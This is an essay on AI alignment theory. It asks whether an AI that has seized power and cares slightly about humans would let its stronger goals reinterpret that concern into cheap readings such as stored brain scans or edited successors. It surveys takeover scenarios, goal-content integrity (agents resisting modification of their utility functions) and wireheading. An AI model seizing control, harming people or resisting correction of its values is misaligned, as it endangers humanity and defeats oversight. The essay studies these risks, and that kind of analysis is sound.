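# How an agent's stronger goals may decide what an ambiguous weak value means

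## How a value can become ambiguous

An AI system may care slightly about human beings and far more about other things. If its picture of the world changes or its power grows, "human beings" could come to have several possible meanings for it instead of one. Some writers on AI safety expect the system's stronger goals to determine which meaning it acts on, favouring whichever interferes with them least. Others expect that an agent able to examine its own values would notice this happening and refuse to let it. The disagreement affects whether we should expect a slight concern for people to protect them at all if AI systems took control of the world.

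### Caring a little

A *weak value* is something an agent cares about for its own sake but gives very little weight, such as a millionth or a trillionth of its total concern. The goals that carry nearly all of the weight are the agent's *main projects*. A simple formula shows how the two fit together:

$$U = (1-w)\,M + w\,H$$

Here $U$ is how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, $M$ is how well its main projects go, $H$ is how well things go for humans, and $w$ is the tiny weight on $H$. Real minds may not add up their concerns so neatly, but the formula separates the size of $w$ from what $H$ measures, which the phrase "caring a little" doesn't distinguish. The ambiguity is in what $H$ measures, though much of the public argument has been about the size of $w$.

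A system that spares people because it hopes to trade with them, or because it fears retaliation from some other power, has a reason to keep them alive but does not value their survival "for its own sake", so it has no weak value in this sense.

Even a trillionth of a large enough total can pay for something. In a reply to Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to want what their makers intend), put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year. He wrote that people together would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Christiano thinks that minds form preferences in a messy way and that few end up with simple, tidy ones. An AI would have dealt with the civilization that built it,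 and he sees many plausible ways it might come to care about that civilization a bit, for better or worse.

The way companies build language models gives some further reason to think an AI might care slightly about humans. A model first learns to predict human writing, which contains much kindness and much cruelty, and its makers then train it to behave in ways people approve of. Neither stage guarantees a lasting concern for humans, but a little could plausibly remain after both. Soares expects very bad outcomes from AI overall, but he called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans".

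Estimates of the chance that an AI would have such a weak value vary widely. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that there was perhaps an 85 percent chance that AIs that had seized power would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. That figure includes motives based on trade as well as care for humans for their own sake, so his probability for a weak value alone may well be lower. One reader who replied to him put the chance of a suitable preference arising from training at around 1 percent. Neither estimate is based on measurement, but the question of ambiguity only requires that the value might exist.

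### How a value can lose its object

The *referent* of a value is the thing in the world that the value is about. People usually don't need to think about it, but a change in the world can make it ambiguous. Suppose a landowner leaves money in her will to preserve the river that runs past her village. Years later, a flood splits the river. A shallow stream remains in the old bed, by the mill and the stone bridge, while most of the water runs down a new channel. The trustees can measure both flows precisely and still not know whether to preserve the old bed, most of the water, or the two channels together. The landowner never had to choose between these because they were the same thing when the river ran in one course. Each option is a *reading*, a candidate answer to what an ambiguous value refers to and what would satisfy it.

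A value can also become ambiguous when the world stays the same and only the agent's understanding of it changes. An *ontology shift* is a change in the basic kinds of thing that an agent's model of the world contains. De Blanc (2011) described the problem this poses for artificial agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. If programmers write a goal in terms of one model and the agent then replaces that model, the goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. The agent then cannot plan towards the goal until something resolves the ambiguity.

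De Blanc's smallest example is an agent that believes a corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. Almost anyone would say that it should still go to the right-hand end, though one could argue, with some strain, for the place next to the end, since the corridor is longer than expected. De Blanc's translation rule, a procedure for carrying a value stated in an old world model into a new one, agrees with common sense here. The example is reassuring partly because so little has changed that the new model still has a right-hand end.

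The standard example of a harder case is a goal to make diamonds. Diamond seems safe to specify because it consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms. A programmer who knows about atoms but not nuclei might give the agent a model in which a carbon atom is a basic object with the label 6. The agent's goal is then to produce as many label-6 objects as possible that are bonded to exactly four others like them. After the agent does some physics, its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, or perhaps only quantum fields, and nothing in it has the label 6.

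People can easily understand that what they called a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, but an agent won't automatically reinterpret the term this way. If its design lets it consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, the best explanation it can find for its experiments may be an enormous computer, made of these atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends it the results. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer, and we couldn't predict what it would do in ours.

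Even an agent that makes the sensible repair must still decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 has six protons, like ordinary carbon, and two more neutrons, and it forms the same bonds. The original goal doesn't settle whether such a diamond counts, because the person who wrote it had no concept of a neutron. More physics won't settle it either, since the agent may already know everything about the isotope. The agent has to judge whether the diamond is worth making. Translating the goal therefore involves a value judgement, which the agent's other goals might influence.

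A value can become ambiguous without any new physics, and *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that this can happen with AI systems already in use. When millions of people write with the help of language models, whether a person or a machine wrote a text becomes an ethical question, and a standard of "honesty" from before that time doesn't settle it. The paper also argues that retraining on new human preferences does not help, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong, since people revise their vocabulary too, and newer data would include some of the revisions. But a model can easily develop new concepts before people do, and an AI that learns much faster than its teachers would be far ahead of them.

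### Four readings of "humans"

A human being today has a body, memories, a continuing stream of experience, wants of their own and human parents. A mind that learned the concept "human" from ordinary life would have met few cases in which one of these was present without the others. Technology that could scan a brain, run the scan on a computer, or redesign people would create such cases. Similarly, "what humans want" could mean the urges people have at this moment, the goals they would state if asked, the goals they would write down after an hour's thought and a talk with friends, or whatever they would conclude after a very long period of reflection.

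Take an AI that has reached this point with a weak concern for humans. Four readings of that concern will serve as the running example:

- **(A)** Living people stay on a sunlit Earth.
- **(B)** Their minds run as simulations on computers, and their bodies are gone.
- **(C)** Records of their brains stay in storage, and nobody ever runs them.
- **(D)** Altered successors live on, and the AI counts them as human.

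Reading A is the one most people have in mind when they hope an AI would leave us alone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky discusses a version in which an AI builds a shell around the Sun to gather its energy but leaves a hole so that light still reaches the Earth, though he does not expect an AI to leave one. Greenblatt distinguishes this from a case in which people survive in shelters while the oceans boil. That case falls outside A because it would keep people alive without preserving the sunlit Earth.

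Reading B appears in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one of their examples, an AI digitizes everybody's brain, puts the results into a simulated environment and leaves them alone. The first people to master the environment then become its permanent dictators. Others might picture a simulation that is pleasant to live in. B therefore covers a wide range of lives, but someone actually lives each of them.

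In C, all the information that made each person who they were still exists, but no one experiences anything. AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario from April 2025, has a similar ending in which an AI kills nearly all of humanity with biological weapons, and robots scan the victims' brains and keep the copies in memory for later study or revival. C is that outcome without the revival. People who pay to have their brains frozen after death believe that they are preserving something, so calling C a form of caring about humans may be less absurd than it sounds. But they are paying for the hope of waking up, which C removes.

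Under Reading D, there are still people who live and act, but they are not the same people as before. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It describes an AI that preserves a version of humanity after editing it to be more palatable. It compares this to human conservationists who, given the chance, would edit child-killing mosquitoes and agonizing parasites out of nature. The size of the edits matters, since people who no longer fall ill have changed much less than people with entirely different wants.

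These writers do not regard the four as equally good ways for humanity to survive. In *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares does not accept an "optimized" facsimile of humanity as a case where the AI spared us. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, counts it as death if an AI uploads people who would not accept this on reflection, or changes people into extremely different ones without their informed consent. Most readers would probably agree with both, but these are human judgments of what an AI did, and the AI's own value may not include them. If it formed that value from cases where A, B, C and D always occurred together, it could not tell from those cases alone which of the four it had cared about.

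### What could happen to the value

Three quite different things could happen to a value in this position. (A fourth possibility is that the value picked out one reading all along and the agent simply follows it, in which case there was no real ambiguity.)

The agent may drop the value. Someone who loses a religious faith may stop trying to please God without any sense of having betrayed him, because they no longer believe there is anyone to please. Similarly, an AI might adopt a model of the world that doesn't include persons. The weight $w$ could stay unchanged, but $H$ would be the same for every plan and so would never affect a decision.

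The value may instead drift, with the agent settling on a reading for reasons unrelated to its main projects, such as which examples came late in its training or which part of the old concept was easiest to express in the new model. Such drift is random only with respect to those projects. Someone who knew the system's whole history might be able to predict it.

Or the agent's main goals may pull it towards the reading that suits them. For example, an AI with other plans for the Earth may come to believe that concern for humans had meant keeping stored records of them. Only this case is *motivated reinterpretation*, which means adopting a reading because it suits one's other goals, while treating it as what the value meant. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect something like this when they write that an AI's other preferences would distort any small preference about people.

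AI 2027 describes a similar case, in which training a model to complete tasks gradually changes its concept of honesty until honesty no longer interferes with the tasks. For example, a false statement stops counting as dishonest if it is only a convenient turn of phrase. The scenario lists this separately from a change in trade-offs, where the model still recognizes its lies as lies but has decided that helpfulness matters more. In the terms used above, changing the concept changes $H$, and changing the trade-off changes $w$. The case differs from the one discussed here in that the training process selects the new meaning, so the model need not have any goal which that meaning serves.

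It is difficult to tell drift from pull after the fact. Suppose the AI ends up with reading C, which suits its main projects best. If drift were equally likely to end at any of the four readings, drift alone would lead to C one time in four. Even a long run of such cases would prove little, because some quirk of the training data might make C more likely in all of them.

We can test whether the value merely drifts or the main projects pull on it by changing how much each reading would take away from those projects while holding everything else fixed. Let $P(r \mid c)$ be the probability that the agent adopts reading $r$, where $c$ lists how much satisfying each of the four readings would take away from the main projects. If the value merely drifts, $P(r \mid c)$ does not depend on $c$. If the main projects exert a pull, $P(r \mid c)$ rises as $r$ takes less away from them relative to the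 other readings. For example, one of the trustees of the river owns a meadow beside the new channel, would like to drain it, and concludes that "the river" has always meant the old bed. She may be right, but if she would have reached the opposite conclusion had her meadow been beside the old bed, her interest in draining it determined her conclusion.

However, an agent can choose an option that takes fewer resources without reinterpreting its value, and the test has to allow for that. It may believe that concern for humans requires A, decide that A takes too many resources for so weak a value, and settle for C as better than nothing. This is an ordinary trade-off, and the agent knows that it has fallen short. If A later required no resources, it would switch to A at once. An agent that had come to believe that its value meant C, and still believed it, would see no reason to switch. So the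 test needs evidence of what the agent takes its value to mean, and how the agent uses its resources is only indirect evidence of that.

It is still unclear whether an agent's main projects would really influence how it interprets a weak value in this way. If they did, it is also unclear whether reflection, meaning the agent's examination and revision of its own values and reasoning, would lead it to resist that influence.

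## The case that stronger goals would choose the reading

Soares set out most of this case in 2023, in an online exchange with Christiano about whether an AI would be even slightly kind. Christiano used "kindness" to mean respecting the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist. Soares thought the word had too many other associations, so he used *pseudokindness* to mean caring, to some degree, about satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents. He conceded that if an AI devoted even a trillionth of its resources to pseudokindness in precisely the right way, he thought there was a decent chance that people alive today would have an enjoyable future. His case therefore depends on how many ways there are of being pseudokind and on what else the AI would like to do with the same resources, rather than on the weight $w$ being too small.

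### Wishes, babies and fish

Suppose an AI uses its trillionth to grant people's wishes. Soares expected that only the most careful and conscientious people would use their wishes in ways that left them alive and well. Or suppose the AI wants to satisfy a baby's preferences. The baby presumably has no wish to grow up, but few parents would think it kind to keep it a baby forever. Handling such cases well takes something like *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were more the people they wished to be.

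Soares accepted that an AI could work out what that was, but he thought it could just as well aim at one of the other things "what humans want" can mean. It would also have to decide what counts as an agent. He thought humans make these choices in a way that could easily have been different, and he expected AIs to make them differently. He also worried about creatures gaining power before wisdom. If their preferences are not very consistent, they might endorse every step in a long series of changes and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Teenagers, for example, might permanently commit themselves to a foolish philosophy if they had the means.

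Soares used an example about fish to argue which of the many readings an agent would choose. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish. But if the same five dollars could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to "ascend" and learn the meaning of friendship, he would spend it on that instead, because that outcome is entangled with the rest of his values.

Let $\Delta H$ be how much worse the friendship option is at giving the fish what they want now, and $\Delta M$ how much better it is by his other values, measured on the same scale. With a weight of $w$ on the fish, he chooses friendship whenever

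$$(1-w)\,\Delta M > w\,\Delta H$$

If $w$ is a millionth, $\Delta M$ needs to be only about a millionth as large as $\Delta H$. So even if what the fish become makes very little difference to the rest of his values, that difference can override the fish's own preferences.

Soares argued more generally that an agent can easily decline to spend even a trillionth of its resources on something if it prefers a close alternative. This is a good reply to the argument that sparing humans would take few resources. That argument addresses an AI that would rather keep those resources, but not one that is happy to spend them on humans in a way it prefers.

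Soares thought people would treat a young alien civilization in the same way. He guessed that we would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than fulfill its desires or leave it alone to mature. One could object that we might copy the civilization, if that took few enough resources, and treat each copy differently. Soares was skeptical but didn't explain why. One possible reason is that nothing in the formula rewards variety, so the second copy would get the same treatment as the first, though it isn't obvious that people value things this way.

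Soares therefore doubted that humans are even one-millionth pseudokind. He thought any wish they have to do right by weaker creatures comes mixed with a wish to influence what those creatures become. Christiano disagreed because he thought most people would consult the creatures they were helping and try something else if the creatures hated it.

Both options in the fish example cost five dollars, so thrift is not a factor. Soares knows roughly what fish want but would rather they had something else. He does not come to believe that satisfying the fish always meant teaching them friendship.

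### A preference coloured by the others

Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument more general in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" as one of millions or billions of preferences, and that it would spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on satisfying that preference. Their best guess is that this still wouldn't help us, because the AI's other preferences would distort that one.

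*Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of the supplement, takes its evidence from how people treat nature. It notes that people campaign for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out in obscurity. The larvae of parasites such as jewel wasps and botflies eat their way out of living animals. If we had the technology, we might well edit the larvae to inject an anaesthetic, or the adults to lay their eggs in plants. An AI with a similar drive to preserve us might edit music or loneliness out of the humans it bred, if it found those traits as repugnant as we find the wasps.

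This is fairly convincing evidence that people's weak values mix with their stronger ones. But the mixing makes conservation more demanding in these cases, because the stronger values give people opinions about nature that a bare wish to preserve it would not include. Pandas need large reserves, so someone who wanted to count as a conservationist with the least effort would do better to protect the earwig. Redesigning a wasp is also more work than leaving it alone.

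The supplement to If Anyone Builds It also contains a list of seven ways in which an AI might care about people getting what they want:

- It grants any wish within a small budget, and humanity ends as soon as somebody wishes for that.
- It keeps people apart so that they can't kill one another, and all but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives with their own wishes.
- It builds a small habitable world that satisfies our spite and vengefulness along with our love.
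- It governs us by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It lets us change, but steers the changes towards its own strange preferences.
- It counts all life forms nearly equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.
- It decides that it can't spare much matter and moves everyone into the neglected simulation described under reading B.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, and the list does show how much "caring about humans" leaves open. It is less clear that the AI's stronger goals would determine what the phrase comes to mean. Other goals play a part in two of the cases, where one AI steers our development to suit its other preferences and another digitizes us to save resources. The remaining five could result from almost any accident in how the AI formed its idea of a person or a want. Even the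 digitizing AI seems to be making an ordinary trade-off, since an AI that "can't spare" the matter presumably knows that bodies would have served its concern for people better.

The chance of a good outcome depends on how likely an AI is to arrive at each outcome, not on the length of the list. One could keep adding bad outcomes to the list, but one could also divide the good outcomes into hundreds of kinds. In judging how likely each outcome is, Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on their expectation that AIs will be very strange.

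### Concepts that come apart

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where Soares and Christiano had their exchange, joined the discussion with a different argument. He thought it plausible, though unlikely overall, that an AI of roughly human ability would share our concept of kindness. But he did not expect the concept to survive the long reflection, much greater power and ontology shifts that the AI would go through on the way to superintelligence.

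Habryka compared this value to the idea that it is important to have a continuous stream of consciousness with a good past and a good future. That idea works well enough for people as they are now, but it would be much harder to apply if they could copy themselves, change their memories and run slightly different versions of themselves. He suspected that "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preferences" were all confused concepts that a better understanding of the world would replace.

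Habryka did not think of this as a loss of kindness. Someone from a pre-modern era might find it strange that future people would do nothing for sky gods or the spirits that make plants grow. Like the lapsed believer described earlier, Habryka doesn't feel that he has abandoned any of his values, because "gods" no longer seems to him to describe anything well, though he still likes them aesthetically. An AI that started out caring somewhat about others might come to see "what humans want" in much the same way.

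One weakness of the comparison is that people gave up on sky gods after concluding that there weren't any, whereas an AI that revised its concepts would still find billions of humans on Earth, whatever it then called them. Greenblatt objected that the argument seemed to imply that humans too, on reflection, would let humanity die out in favour of something else, which he found implausible. Habryka replied that Greenblatt would of course endorse whatever his own reflection led him to, but doubted that Greenblatt would endorse the results of an AI's reflection, or even of many other people's.

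Habryka mostly described drift. He called the way the concept changes "very chaotic", thought it might happen in thousands or even millions of ways, and would not have been surprised to end up disagreeing with other humans. If the result is that sensitive to the starting conditions, the main projects are at most one influence among many. He did suggest, while stressing that this was very speculative, that the change might lead an AI to care about an idealized version of humans, which for a language model could be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text. But that ideal would come from the AI's own idea of a human, and no rival goal would need to interfere.

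Soares had made a related argument in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). An AI that examines itself will look for conflicts among its goals and try to resolve them. It might notice that it is nice only when there is a smiling human in front of its camera, and remove the inconsistency by discarding niceness instead of extending it to people it can't see. Small differences in how an AI resolves such conflicts could therefore greatly change what it does. In a footnote in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say they mostly don't expect something like a concern for free people to survive once a young AI starts reflecting and modifying itself.

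However, an example in *Niceness is unnatural* counts against the idea that stronger goals usually win. Someone greatly enjoys being snide about a rival group but has a slight doubt about it, and on reflection the doubt leads them to stop. Soares wrote that the pleasure's greater strength is not much evidence that it will win as the capacity to reflect grows. If he is right, we can't infer that an AI's main projects will decide what its weak value means just because they carry nearly all the weight.

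In a 2024 discussion of the exchange, one contributor came closer to describing a directed pull, arguing that a reflecting AI would break its concept of "niceness" or "a human" into parts and reassemble them into something it valued at least as much and that fit better with its other values. The contributor compared this to how people who love their country's culture would still rewrite a good deal of it if they could, and how people who love dogs prefer them obedient and clean. The contributor admitted an important exception, that most people wouldn't take their friends apart to improve them even with godlike power. The contributor explained that human care for friends developed over thousands of years in which people who were cared for badly pushed back, and that people can't push back nearly as effectively on an AI during its training.

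This predicts which way the meaning would move. A reading could become more compatible with the AI's other values by taking fewer resources from them, but a more compatible reading could also take more resources, just as training a dog takes more work than leaving it untrained.

### From the most useful reading to the cheapest

The *cheapest reading* of a weak value is the one whose satisfaction takes the fewest resources from the main projects. The argument that an AI would adopt it needs something like these steps:

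1. The AI has a weak value concerning humans.
2. New concepts or new powers leave that value with several readings.
3. The AI's stronger goals influence which reading it adopts.
4. They favour the reading that takes the fewest resources from them.
5. The AI regards that reading as what its value meant.

Soares, Yudkowsky and Habryka doubt that an AI would have the weak value but are willing to suppose it does. (Greenblatt is more hopeful, but in the discussion of his 2025 notes he gave only about a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough about keeping humans alive, for its own sake, to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it.) They argue at length that the value would have many readings, and the fish and wasp examples give some support to the claim that other goals would influence the choice. The conclusion also requires that this influence would favour the reading that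 takes the fewest resources to satisfy, and that the AI would then mistake that reading for what its value had meant. Neither the exchange nor the supplement contains an argument for either step.

Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight does argue from the resources an AI would give up by sparing Earth some sunlight, but he was discussing AIs that don't care about humans at all, so his argument doesn't bear on how an AI would interpret a slight concern for them.

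A reading can benefit the AI's main projects as well as take resources from them. Let $c_r$ be the resources that reading $r$ takes from those projects, and $b_r$ the benefit it gives them, in the same units. An AI that chose for humans as Soares chooses for the fish would take the most useful reading, which is the one with the lowest $c_r - b_r$. Suppose that storing records of everyone's brain (reading C) takes 1 unit and returns nothing. Keeping altered successors (reading D) takes 50 units, but the AI has altered them so much to its liking that they return 60 units of benefit to its main projects. C then takes the fewest resources, but D is the most useful, because $c_r - b_r$ is $-10$ for D and $1$ for C.

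In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares come close to arguing that humans would be of no use to the main projects under any reading. They imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Humans are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into much more symmetrical things. They think the same reasoning applies to truth, beauty and almost any other goal that isn't specifically about people. If they are right, every $b_r$ is close to zero and the most useful reading is the one that takes the least.

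This is probably the best way to complete the argument, but it doesn't fit easily with the wasp example, in which the AI has preferences about what humans should be like and is willing to make some effort to satisfy them. Yudkowsky and Soares can hold both views, since an AI might have no use for humans and still mildly prefer that they not feel lonely. But having no use for humans favours something like C, while wanting to edit them favours D, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't try to work out which would matter more.

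The same page describes how factory farms came to keep chickens in terrible conditions, but this is not direct evidence that a stronger goal would choose whichever reading takes the fewest resources. The farms were looking for a cheaper way to produce eggs, and no farmer decided that "egg" had always meant a powdered substitute. Lower costs also served the desire for eggs itself, because they meant more eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI which stored its symmetrical humans compactly could make more of them. So an AI could use very few resources on each human without any stronger goal having interfered with what it valued about them.

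In the 2023 exchange, Soares and Yudkowsky did mention stored brains, but as records an AI might keep to sell to distant aliens rather than as a way of being kind.

Soares's expectations shifted during that exchange. He first guessed that there are so many ways to care about weak agents that people would end up dead and wouldn't survive even in a warped form, though he wasn't sure he would put this above 90 percent. By the end, Christiano had moved him somewhat towards the view that an AI with more or less random goals would keep existing humans around and "warp them in some direction it prefers". He gave this at least 1 chance in 1,000 and did not know where he would settle. This outcome is much more like D than C. In his response to Greenblatt's notes, he wrote that weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted and that existing people probably wouldn't be the optimum. That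 again describes an AI choosing what it likes best, and he did not mention the resources needed.

Which replies work also depends on whether the AI favors a reading because it takes fewer resources or because it is more useful. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if a superintelligence keeps humanity around at all, it has no reason to do so less well than the allotted resources allow. This seems right for the worry about readings that take fewer resources, because once the AI has set the resources aside, choosing such a reading saves nothing for its main projects. It doesn't answer the fish example, in which Soares has already decided to spend the five dollars and still prefers friendship.

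An AI in Soares's position would know that it was overriding what people wanted, unless its other goals had also affected its judgement of what that was and led it to believe that a convenient reading was the true one. This could happen if it compared whole plans by all of its values at once, without considering the meaning of its weak value separately, and then took whatever the chosen plan did with humans to be what it had cared about. Alternatively, its concern for humans might have been mixed with its other preferences from the start, as Soares thinks human kindness is. In that case, the AI would be doing what it had always wanted when it edited us, rather than reinterpreting a value, and we would have been wrong to think that it wanted what we did.

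## The case that the agent would protect the value's meaning

If an AI could foresee that its slight concern for humans would turn into a concern for stored brain records, it would have a reason to prevent the change. It can judge the change only by the standards it has beforehand, and by those standards the change leads to a worse future. Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of this argument in *The basic AI drives* and concluded that almost all systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function is the rule an agent uses to score outcomes, such as $U$ in the formula for a weak value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this tendency *goal-content integrity* in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

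### A change of values is an act

Suppose an AI's concern for humans currently means reading A, that living people stay on a sunlit Earth, and the AI could come to understand it as reading C, that records of their brains stay in storage. The argument has four steps:

1. Adopting C is an act with consequences, just as building a factory is.
2. The AI predicts those consequences. If it took its concern to mean C, it would scan everybody, store the records and use the Earth for something else.
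3. It scores that future by its present values.
4. Its present values count unused records as nearly worthless, so the future scores badly on $H$ and the AI declines to adopt C.

The later AI would be satisfied with its records, but that gives the present AI no reason to accept the change, because it cares about living people and not about how satisfied it will be. In Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess-playing robot would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

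Choosing C leaves more resources for the main projects, which might raise $U$ as a whole, but the AI can settle for C as an ordinary trade-off without reinterpreting its value. A new interpretation changes its behaviour only in situations where A *would* be worth it, and in those situations it makes the AI choose wrongly by its present standards. Suppose the AI stores everyone's brain because it urgently needs the Earth, and a million years later it has planets to spare. If its value still means A, it revives people and gives them a planet, but if the value has come to mean C, it leaves them in storage.

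So if an agent makes every choice by one consistent standard and gives up nothing by keeping its values as they are, it can lose something through motivated reinterpretation but can't gain anything. This seems to me the best argument on this side of the debate.

 

### When an agent would refuse to change its goals

Whether an agent reasons this way depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked this out for agents that can rewrite their own goals. In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other chooses the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. Let $u_t$ be the agent's present utility function and $u_{t+1}$ the one it chooses. Let $\pi$ be its present way of selecting actions and $\pi_{t+1}$ its way of selecting them after the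 change. The paper defines three kinds of agent, which differ in the value $Q$ that they assign to an action:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t} + \gamma V_t^{\pi}\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t} + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what the world might do next, $V$ is the value of everything that follows, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The subscript $t$ on $V$ means that the agent scores later steps with its current utility function.

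| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | Attitude to changing its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its later goals | its present policy | seeks easier goals |
| Ignorant | its present goals | its present policy | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present goals | its changed policy | avoids harmful changes |

The paper illustrates the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent types the command, because it then gets the highest possible total, $1/(1-\gamma)$, however badly it plays. An ignorant agent cares about chess but expects to keep playing as before whatever it does to itself. Typing the command makes no difference to its calculation, so it might do so by accident. A realistic agent foresees that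 the command would leave its later self with no reason to win, so it doesn't type it.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally according to the original utility function. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, whereas this result covers every optimal policy.

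The theorem holds for any positive weight. If a change of meaning lowers $H$ and brings no gain elsewhere, a realistic agent rejects it even when $w$ is a trillionth, so weakness alone doesn't leave a value unprotected.

The trustee who decides that "the river" always meant the bed away from her meadow is more like the hedonistic agent, since her new reading lets her feel that she has been faithful to the landowner. But a fully hedonistic AI would make its main projects trivial too. For those projects to distort only its weak value, the AI would have to be realistic about them and hedonistic about its concern for humans. People may well be like this, but it isn't obvious why an AI would be. Everitt and colleagues did warn that agents built to optimize their utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, would have an incentive to change their goals.

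The theorem also covers only changes to the utility function. As the paper notes, a realistic chess agent might leave its goals alone and tamper with the program that reports who won. Similarly, $H$ could remain "how well things go for humans" while the AI revised its model of the world in a way that changed what it classed as human. To object, the AI would have to notice that an ordinary-looking improvement to its model also changed what it valued. The paper assumes that the agent knows the effects of each self-modification, and its conclusion lists relaxing that assumption as an important next step.

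### Caring as a guide to revision

Habryka argued in the 2023 exchange that a concept such as kindness would stop being coherent as an AI reflected. One participant replied that a concern for the preferences of weak agents might guide how the AI revised its values and its picture of the world. An agent that already cares a little about people would decide what "people" means partly out of that concern. The same participant doubted that such a concern would favour whichever plan scored highest on an internal measure of respect, because a nice person isn't trying to be as nice as possible. This matters because Soares expected the worst results from pushing a slightly wrong version of the value to an extreme.

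Another comment, under Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, argues more generally that agents won't put themselves through a process of self-improvement if they can predict that the result will horrify them. An AI that starts with any trace of kindness would therefore steer towards something recognizably kind.

Habryka answered that he expected the AI's reflection to horrify *him*, because the AI would have different assumptions about ethics and would trade off its values differently. He didn't expect his own reflection to feel horrifying from the inside. He compared this to people who sincerely endorse hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering ultimately matter, after reflection that he finds deeply horrifying. His reply gives humans a good reason to worry, but it doesn't support the idea that stronger goals would take over a weak value, because an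 AI could follow its concern for others faithfully and still reach conclusions that Habryka would hate.

How well a value guides its own revision may depend on its form. In *Robustness of positive values*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, recommends giving an AI a motive to protect, save or help people instead of a motive not to kill them. He thinks a motive to help "can chain into itself across time". An AI that wants people to be safe next year has a reason to make sure it still wants this then, because otherwise it would stop helping. An AI that only objects to killing someone now may not object to a change that would later remove this objection.

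An agent might also want to keep a value because it likes being the sort of agent that has it. *Broad Picture of Human Values* describes how people may resist losing a part of their personality that they like, whatever effect the loss would have on the world, but may go to a therapist to get rid of a crippling fear of spiders, which they don't value having. An AI could regard its slight concern for humans in either way. If it saw the concern as a leftover from training, it might remove it, and the value would be lost rather than reinterpreted.

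### When people don't want the help

Christiano's replies to Soares, reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, suggest that the reactions of the people concerned are a more definite guide. He contrasted caring about how cows look with caring about whether actual cows get what they want. Someone who cares about what the cows want tries to understand their preferences and avoids doing anything they would find crazy and perverse if they understood it. Christiano accepted that some utilitarians, if they didn't reflect, might "help" people in a way that most people would consider as bad as murder, but he thought this was unusual.

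He asked Soares to imagine a weaker species that can talk and poses no reason for humans to kill it. Before the humans arrive, one of the creatures hopes they will leave its kind alone with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is sure that the humans will have strong opinions about what its society should look like and will impose changes as bad as murder. Christiano thought that respecting someone's preferences in practice usually involves ideas such as autonomy and self-determination. An agent could use these ideas without working out what the creatures would want after ideal reflection, and still avoid killing them all.

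Consulting people would rule out reading C fairly quickly, because most would refuse to die in exchange for a record that nobody ever runs. Many would also refuse reading B, a life in simulation. With reading D, altered successors, the result depends on when the AI asks. The successors might be delighted with what they have become, so the AI would have to consult people before altering them.

Soares replied that the creatures might never dislike the help, and returned to his worry about a long series of changes endorsed one at a time. The creatures approve each change based on their preferences at that point, but they would have rejected the final result based on their original preferences. An AI that asks before each change therefore never hears an objection. A realistic agent in Everitt's sense avoids this problem when it changes itself, because it evaluates the whole series with its original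 utility function. People often can't look that far ahead, and Soares doubted that an AI with a slight concern for them would do it on their behalf.

One commenter asked whether the worst case would just be leaving the creatures alone, since someone who fears ruining them can decline to give them any new power. The commenter also saw no reason why a person who cares about an alien's preferences couldn't care about how the alien wants to reflect on them, since that is also a preference. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, similarly took strict non-intervention as a first approximation to pseudokindness. The AI would set aside some computing power, let people and their surroundings run on it, and not interfere. Nesov acknowledged that isolation isn't safe either, since the risk humanity now faces from AI arose on Earth.

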